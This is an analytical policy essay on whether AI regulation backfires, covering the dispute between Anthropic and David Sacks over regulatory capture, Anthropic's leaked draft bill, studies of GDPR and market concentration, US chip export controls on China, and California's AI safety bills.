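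When Anthropic proposed tougher rules the following June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Such accusations followed in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei replied at length on X.

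Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei wrote that whether regulation helps big companies depends on what is in it. Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power whatever the law says, because powerful models take so much computing to train and run.

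Sacks answered that any agency for AI would resemble the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues, because models would have to wait for testing and approval. He added that he and his allies thought frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei thought it too powerful to distribute. Sacks was therefore making a true backfire claim, that rules meant to make AI safer would make it more dangerous.

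Sacks and Amodei were partly talking about different mechanisms. Amodei's exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about fixed costs, but not to the complaint about queues, because a queue hurts the start-up that is about to become a serious rival. Rules that require a developer to publish test results don't create a queue. Sacks was attacking a licensing system, and his objection applies to Anthropic's proposals only as far as they amount to one.

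Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though restaurants have to follow many rules and big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but not how many restaurants there would be with lighter rules. Opening a restaurant also takes far less money than training a frontier model.

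### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the June framework. If Sacks was right, the bill should have imposed burdens that only Anthropic could easily bear, but the loudest complaints came from safety advocates, who thought it required too little of the company.

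*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page draft bill in detail. The Commerce Department would regulate frontier models, outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The draft set the computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and added a revenue test of $500 million.

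The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the department would have to make its case in court, and that the bill would preempt, or override, some state AI laws, including those on public disclosure and incident reporting.

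Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would certify themselves and nobody would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that nothing required it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

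Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft a few days later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mainly about AI and takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, reprinted the defence with a hostile commentary in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. The company had copied the thresholds for harm from Californian law. He compared the court procedure to how American law already handles urgent workplace dangers, and said that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He promised to rewrite the preemption section to leave states a larger role.

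Mowshowitz found the comparison with workplaces absurd. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He accepted that officials could abuse this power, but concluded that Anthropic seemed to have put its business interests first.

Sacks and Mowshowitz both accuse Anthropic of shaping the law to suit itself, but they have opposite laws in mind. The draft is poorly suited to entrenching the largest companies. It exempts small firms, lets developers choose and pay their evaluators, and doesn't require approval before a model goes on sale. These provisions keep compliance cheap for large companies too, and preemption would protect them from stricter state rules. Such benefits to large companies fit Stigler's theory, but they wouldn't put a start-up at much of a disadvantage.

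The draft also offers some evidence of strategic use, because it departs from Anthropic's public positions. In June the company had called for standards for evaluators and a power, beyond existing law, to block models. It had also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. The draft contained no standards for evaluators, and by Calvin's reading it might have weakened the power to block models. Haste could explain one weak clause, but it is less convincing as an explanation for several that all favour the developer. Still, Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. A company that wanted only to minimise its duties would have left those provisions out.

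In a December post reproduced by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), Amodei admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as something close to a finished bill. He said the company would support mandatory testing and audits, with federal law serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. People will be able to check that promise against the bills Anthropic supports.

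### What happened after Europe's data protection law

AI laws are too new to have produced much direct evidence on whether they entrench big companies. The best-measured comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law that limits how companies collect and share personal data. Regulators began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

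In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. The sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent.

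The 17 percent is a rise in a concentration index, not in any company's market share. The usual index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. If four vendors have 25 percent each, the index is 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one of them grows to 43 percent and the others shrink to 19 percent each, the index rises about 17 percent, to 1,849 + 3 × 361 = 2,932.

Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook. It didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that it happened because website owners dropped smaller vendors. By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and the overall concentration had returned to their old levels. The exception was advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year.

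*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before the law took effect until six months after. It also found that sites cut back on outside vendors, and that less popular sites changed the most. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share of the smaller market grew. Sites outside Europe with no European audience also made changes, although the law didn't apply to them.

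A third study measured the entry of new apps, which matters more for the argument about start-ups. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

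None of these studies could show exactly what would have happened without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group because the law reached so much of the internet. Vendor use had also been growing for years. They are most confident about their results for the first week, because little else had time to change. European regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and companies may have returned to their old practices once they noticed. If so, the return to normal reflects the effect of a poorly enforced law, and strict enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

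The GDPR did achieve part of its purpose. Peukert and colleagues found a sustained fall in websites' use of third-party cookies, which can track people from site to site. Market concentration was therefore an unwanted side effect of the law rather than a backfire, unless the law's purpose was to weaken Google.

The results apply only partly to AI. The GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones, while the AI rules that Anthropic has supported exempt small developers. An exemption would probably prevent most of the damage that Janssen and colleagues found among app makers. It might not prevent the kind of losses the vendors had, because those came from customers leaving. A hospital choosing between a large developer with an independently evaluated model and an exempt start-up with no evaluation may pick the large developer, just as nervous website owners stayed with Google. Frontier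 AI is also already concentrated because training a model is expensive, so it would be easy to blame a law for concentration that would have happened anyway.

### What entrenchment would look like

The table sets out what we should expect to see after a new AI rule if it entrenches the largest companies, and if it doesn't.

| Evidence | If the rule entrenches large companies | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
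| Entry | Fewer new companies build models covered by the rule than before, or than in similar places without it. Some stay just below the threshold. | New companies keep crossing the threshold. Those that fail blame the cost of chips and staff. |
| Market shares | The leaders gain share soon after the rule takes effect, most of all where customers worry about compliance. | Shares change when companies release better or cheaper models, not when rules take effect. |
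| Lobbying | Large companies support the rule together, ask for licences and try to remove exemptions. Small ones oppose it. | Large companies resist the rule or disagree about it, and those in favour accept exemptions for small ones. |

Lobbying is easier to observe than market entry or market shares, but it is less reliable evidence of whether a rule entrenches the largest companies. Companies can misjudge how a law will affect them, and some executives support a rule because they think it will prevent a disaster. Collecting enough data on entry and market shares may take years.

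### Government access to models before release

Events in the United States in June 2026 came close to a test case for this claim. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation the next day. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that companies now face a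 licensing system in practice.

If that is right, the arrangement could cause the delays Sacks warned about, under the administration he had served. A 30-day wait would cost the start-up in the earlier example $20 million, while a large developer would keep selling its older models. The June withdrawal hurt Anthropic, the company Sacks accused of capture, but Anthropic could absorb the loss. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, up from $47 billion in May. A start-up whose only model was withdrawn would have had nothing to sell for 19 days.

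That is an argument about how the system could entrench large companies, but there is not yet evidence that it has. Nobody has published a count of new developers entering the framework or giving up because of it. Anthropic's growth after June doesn't settle whether the system has shifted market shares, because Bloomberg attributed much of that growth to demand for coding tools, and a company's revenue can rise while its market share falls.

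The lobbying mostly fits the right-hand column of the table. In May, for example, the large companies reportedly resisted compulsory evaluation. Amodei called for mandatory testing a few weeks later, but in a framework that exempted small developers. The large companies also disagree about state laws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill and that OpenAI objected to them. The companies seem to have put more effort into limiting the government's power over their own models than into using it against smaller competitors.

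This could change if the voluntary framework became compulsory and had long queues, or if it reached developers well below the frontier. Waiting times by developer size would be the most useful thing for the government to publish. But in November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

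## The claim that chip export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but they are better known for their role in the American rivalry with China. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. Opponents say the policy pushes China to build the industry Washington wants to hold back. Unlike most backfire claims about AI, this one has a fair amount of economic research behind it, though hardly any of it covers AI chips.

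### The controls

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Officials refuse licences by default for exports to most Chinese firms on the list. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts no more than 25 Chinese additions to the list in any year before 2018 and an average of 140 a year since.

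The rule of 7 October 2022 went further because it covered the whole country. American firms needed a licence to sell any Chinese customer the most powerful AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses. Japan and the Netherlands, where the other leading makers of chipmaking equipment are based, later added their own restrictions.

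Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. Officials tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In December 2024 the government restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips quickly. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 it approved the H200, which Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever cleared for China.

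Even so, Washington was still tightening other controls in November 2026, according to Milton Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. Two bills before Congress would go further. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to block sales of advanced chips to China.

These reversals make the policy hard to evaluate. A Chinese company planning a data centre in 2025 couldn't know whether Nvidia's chips would be on sale six months later. That uncertainty, rather than any particular ban, may explain some of the move to Chinese suppliers.

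### Jensen Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known version of the backfire claim. In Taipei in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he told investors a week later that the restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors and that a $50 billion market was "effectively closed to US industry". That autumn he said China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* set out to check that claim.

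By December 2026, Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, Huang argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market, where it could expand and set its own technical standards. He said the United States should not repeat the mistake it had made with 5G mobile networks.

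His 2026 claim is more careful than the one he made in Taipei in 2025, when he said the controls had already failed, because it describes only what they might lead to. The comparison with 5G gives the claim little support. Huawei became a leading supplier of 5G equipment before the United States put it on the Entity List, so its success shows that a Chinese company can dominate a technology without help from American export controls.

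Two days later, Huang's written statement to the Senate Banking Committee left out the protected-market argument. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Nvidia must comply with whatever the government decides. The omission is a poor example of dropping an argument when it becomes inconvenient, which can be a sign of strategic use. The hearing was largely about smuggling, the statement was three pages long, and he had made the full argument to the House that same week.

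### Why Nvidia's market share can't settle it

The controls could affect at least four things: Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, the number of AI chips Chinese companies make, how much Chinese firms innovate, and how much AI computing power China has in total. People on both sides often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

Suppose that without controls China would have acquired 100 units of AI computing power in a year. The table shows two possible outcomes with controls.

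| | Without controls | With controls, China falls short | With controls, China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power from Nvidia chips | 80 | 10 | 25 |
| Computing power from Chinese chips | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| Nvidia's share | 80% | 20% | 20% |

An opinion article published by Tech Policy Press notes that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago, and finds the results of the controls hard to defend. But a shift away from Nvidia would be expected whether the controls failed or worked as intended, since a ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China is bound to reduce its sales there. For example, a fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 80 to 20 percent could leave China with half the computing power it would have had without the controls, or with a quarter more.

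The middle case is also awkward for defenders of the controls, because Chinese companies make twice as many chips as they would have otherwise. If the controls were meant to limit China's computing power, the extra 20 units offset only part of the 70 that Nvidia no longer supplies. But if they were meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking, they have backfired. The 2022 rule had both aims, so anyone who calls it a success or a failure should specify which aim they mean.

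Beijing has also reduced Nvidia's share. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the H200 products that its American licences covered. Although the American government had partly reopened the market, H200 shipments to customers in China came to less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If Beijing will protect Huawei's home market itself, lifting the American controls won't open it. Critics of the controls can reply that China turned against Nvidia only because the controls had shown how risky it was to depend on an American supplier. That may be right, but it implies that lifting the controls now would recover less than Huang suggests.

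Total computing power is the most important of the four for the race to build advanced AI. It is also the hardest to measure, because official sales figures miss both restricted chips sold inside China and chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a 2024 report of vendors in Shenzhen selling restricted chips by the hundreds or thousands. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's chair, complaining that Chinese developers were renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

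### The 2007 rule

The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from an older policy. In June 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products from the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products from the 18 dropped categories.

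They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If affected firms raised their research spending from 10 to 18 while unaffected firms went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be the increase of 8 minus the increase of 2, or 6. The method assumes that, without the export controls, spending at the affected firms would have changed as much as it did at the unaffected firms.

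The controls cut affected firms' imports of the controlled products by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries, so other foreign suppliers didn't make up for the loss. The affected firms' spending on research and development (R&D) then rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to the comparison group. Their sales fell by 3.4 percent.

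Chinese companies that supplied such products to the affected firms also responded, increasing their patent applications in the controlled technologies by 361 percent. The suppliers had filed very few such applications before, so this was an increase of about 0.07 per firm per year, from a base of roughly 0.02. The economists had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records because earlier records weren't available.

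The main weakness is that officials didn't choose the 18 categories at random. They considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it America exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Importers of the controlled products might therefore have developed differently even without the controls. Liu and colleagues checked this by pairing each affected firm with an unaffected one that had looked very similar before 2007. The increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. They also leave open whether the extra effort led to lasting gains in technology, and whether the controls were worth having despite that effort.

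### What happens to firms on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List seem to conflict. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that weren't. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms didn't seem close to collapse. However, the sample included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which would exclude many that had closed. The data also can't show whether firms moved business to new, unlisted companies, which would make the real losses smaller.

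Two studies of patents reached opposite results. The first, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024), examined 182 listed firms and found that patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed more patents overall, but this increase disappeared when the sample included only firms that were already patenting.

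Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that listing raised patent applications by about 66 percent. If anything, this understates their result, because the figure is a logarithmic coefficient of 0.66, which corresponds to a rise of roughly 94 percent (e^0.66 ≈ 1.94). But their sample included only 30 affected companies, all traded on mainland stock exchanges.

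Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, help explain some of the disagreement. They found that listing reduced firms' total assets but had no significant effect on R&D spending. Many earlier studies measured R&D as a share of assets, which can rise without any extra research. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and spends 10 on R&D. If its assets fall by 36 percent to 64 and its R&D spending stays the same, its R&D share rises from 10 percent to 15.6 percent. A researcher looking only at this share would conclude that the firm had become more innovative.

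| Study | Affected firms | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products controlled in 2007 | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3%, sales down 3.4% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the Entity List | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 firms on the Entity List | Patents down 9.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded firms on the Entity List | Patents up about 66% as reported |
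| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms on the Entity List, 2015–2022 | R&D unchanged, assets down |

Most of these results are compatible. The 2007 rule denied firms particular products but otherwise let them operate much as before. Their sales fell only slightly, so they still had money for research. The Entity List cuts a named firm off from nearly all American technology and may frighten its customers and partners. Such a firm can lose half its revenue and still file more patents, especially if the government helps. Hayakawa and Yang found that the firms facing the strictest licensing received more subsidies.

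The two patent studies are harder to reconcile, because both measured how listing affected patent applications. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, matched listed firms to others with similar patent histories, and covered firms listed up to 2019. Zhang and colleagues also counted lesser kinds of patent and included firms listed later. The firms in their study may also have had fewer American partners to lose. The two teams could reanalyze their data together to find out which difference matters most.

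Cao and colleagues found that patenting by unlisted Chinese firms fell slightly in the same fields as listed firms and in fields that build on that technology, but rose modestly in fields that supply it. The increase fits what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers after 2007. If controls strengthen Chinese industry, the gains may be mainly among companies that make substitutes for American parts, so a study of listed firms alone could miss them.

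### From 2007 to today's chips

The motive carries over best from the 2007 controls. A Chinese company that can't buy a part it needs has a reason to develop a replacement, and other companies have a reason to sell it one. That should be as true of AI chips as of the products controlled in 2007, so the current controls have very likely increased Chinese research into chips.

Whether the research will succeed is much less clear. A patent application is a sign of effort, and sometimes of a subsidy for filing patents, but an AI chip is useful only if a factory can make it in large numbers without too many defects. An importer that lost an American component in 2007 could often still buy the machines to make something similar. The current controls cut off access to Nvidia's best products and also keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the best equipment for making rivals to them.

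The backfire claim is much stronger against bans on selling China finished chips, which give Chinese chipmakers more customers, than against bans on selling those chipmakers machines, which make it harder to serve those customers. The ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that chip bans are hastening China's rise but supports limits on the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Likewise, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that denying China American-designed chips will push it to develop its own. The title limits the criticism to "overly aggressive" bans, which leaves room to support other controls.

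### Huawei's shortfall

McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the controls are working and should remain. His main evidence is that Huawei can't match Nvidia. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, he concedes that Huawei has made progress in designing AI chips but argues that three shortages hold it back. It lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest circuits, and enough capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Its access to high-bandwidth memory is also restricted. He told ChinaTalk that the AI chip industry differs from others in which China has replaced foreign suppliers.

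Making advanced chips is difficult for everyone, so Huawei's shortfall doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it. The stronger evidence is that Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC used to make the best designs from Huawei's chip-design arm, until American restrictions stopped it, as Cao and colleagues describe. Huawei would almost certainly have better chips today if TSMC still made them. But those restrictions and the ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet machines both predate October 2022, so McGuire's evidence is better evidence about the effects of the older controls than about those of the ban on selling Nvidia's chips.

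Huang's protected-market argument depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, keeping Nvidia out of China won't increase Huawei's production this year, but it will let Huawei charge more, and the profits may pay for better chips later. If Huawei instead has idle factories and too few buyers, the ban will raise production immediately. The shortages McGuire describes suggest that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. So as long as the equipment controls hold, Huang's argument is weaker in the short run, though it may still be right about the next decade.

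Estimates of Chinese output are rough and inconsistent. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would put 2025 output at about 300,000, well above Kessler's maximum. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), a polemic against the controls, says Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, though higher prices could account for some of that increase. For comparison, Nvidia's revenue was more than $200 billion in the financial year ending in January 2026.

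Critics are right that Chinese chipmaking is advancing quickly, with growth of 60 percent in a year, but they would still have to show that it is advancing faster than it would have without the controls. For the controls to have increased China's computing power, Huawei's extra chips would have to more than replace the Nvidia chips China would otherwise have bought. Huawei's current sales are far too small to make that likely. There is good support for the claim that controls give Chinese firms more reason to develop their own chips, but very little evidence that they have already given China more computing power.

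### China's earlier plans

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund. A year later it published *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan that aimed for leadership in ten sectors, including information technology. Chinese planners hoped to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. A second round of the fund followed in 2019, and a third, worth $47 billion, in May 2024.

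These dates fit both sides' arguments. The third round was the largest and came after the 2022 controls, as critics would expect. But the second was also larger than the first, so the fund was already growing before those controls. The second round began a few months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, though, so it may have been a reaction too. We can't tell from three rounds alone how much of the growth was a response to US restrictions and how much reflected China's existing ambitions.

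*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the whole semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS says such predictions deserve to be taken seriously, and elsewhere describes a "whole-of-nation effort" to do without Western chip technology. The network is good evidence that companies are reorganising around domestic suppliers. Yet Ren's target is close to the one planners had set for 2025. The two targets may not measure the same thing, but their similarity suggests that the controls changed the plan's urgency more than its ambition.

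Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the 2019 listing than before it. Hayakawa and Yang report that it rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, the last full year before the listing, or about 19 percent a year. It then grew by about 12 percent a year, to 161.5 billion yuan in 2022. At the earlier rate, it would have reached around 206 billion. Someone who looked only at the years after 2019 would miss this slowdown and see a surge in research following the sanctions.

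That doesn't prove the listing reduced Huawei's research. Rapid growth rarely lasts, and one might have expected a company that had lost so many sales to cut its research budget rather than increase it. Huawei may also have moved money from phones to chips, which the total wouldn't show. But the figures are a reason not to credit the controls with everything Chinese companies have done since.

### What the speakers stand to gain

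Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing the controls. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion, and the company earns very little of it. Nvidia also wants developers everywhere to keep using CUDA, the software that ties their programs to its chips, and Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, identifies keeping CUDA relevant as one of the company's goals. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years boosting profits at the expense of national security. Nvidia's lobbying is poor evidence for or against the claim, but people outside the chip industry make the same case. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, also argues that the United States is building the rival it fears.

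Anthropic has a stake in the other side of the dispute. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", and the company called for stronger action against smuggling. He presents this as a matter of safety and national security, but Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, and controls that deprive them of computing power protect its business. Anthropic also needs many chips, so it may benefit if fewer go abroad. Mueller accuses AI companies that support the controls of seeking protection from competition, much the same charge that Sacks made about safety rules. McGuire has a different kind of stake. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the 2022 controls, so he may be reluctant to conclude that they backfired.

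Chinese state media have long insisted that American restrictions only speed up China's progress toward self-reliance. Their claim is no better as evidence than Nvidia's lobbying, because it might persuade Washington to lift the restrictions and it encourages Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

In 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component Huawei needs to make AI chips. At the time, the government was also discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's finished chips. A government that wanted to build up its own chipmakers would try to get the parts they lack and keep out competing products. Beijing may be mistaken about what helps its industry, and it also says it has security concerns about Nvidia's chips. Still, its behaviour fits the view that bans on finished chips help Chinese chipmakers while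 bans on components and equipment hurt them. Indicators for judging future controls should therefore track the two kinds of ban separately.

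## The claim that AI safety laws drive developers away and hand the lead to China

The United States designed its chip controls to slow Chinese AI, but opponents of domestic safety laws argue that those laws slow American AI. They predict that developers will leave any state that regulates them, or leave the country, and that China will pull ahead. If a Chinese lead makes the world more dangerous, laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe will have made one more likely.

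### The argument in three premises

The full argument needs three premises:

1. A safety law slows the developers it covers or makes them move.
2. Less careful developers gain the lead as a result.
3. The world is then less safe than it would have been without the law.

The first two are empirical and depend on how many months a law delays a developer, how far ahead that developer was, and how careful its rivals are. The third is mostly empirical but also involves a value judgement, because people disagree about how to weigh an accident at an American company against the Chinese government having the most powerful AI.

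Many opponents mostly argue for the first premise, that safety laws drive developers away. But if a company moves from San Francisco to Austin, California's loss of tax revenue is only a harmful side effect of the law. The law backfires only if the company also becomes less careful, making AI more dangerous.

The second premise depends on the size of the delay. If a law delays American developers by one month when they are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they still lead by seven months. If they are only three months ahead and the law delays them by four, Chinese developers take the lead by a month. Even then, the law has backfired only if losing the lead does more harm than the law's precautions prevent.

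### Three state laws

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, started the dispute. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* says it covered models that took at least $100 million and 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. They would also have needed a way to switch off models under their control.

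Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". The second objection has the beginnings of a different backfire claim, that the law would make people careless, but he offered no evidence for it. He didn't predict that companies would leave, though he did mention the danger of curtailing innovation, so the opponents' economic arguments may have had some influence.

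Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter law. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. Legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

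The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own law at that point. The state's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so most of its effects on developers are still to come.

### What opponents of SB 1047 predicted

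Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the boldest forecast. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that most start-ups "will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries" and that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned of losing developers to other states and to other countries, including China. The firm disclosed that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

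OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, expected the burden on small companies to encourage companies to leave, and said even a slight migration could hurt the state's budget. Google claimed the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). A group of trade associations said in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security.

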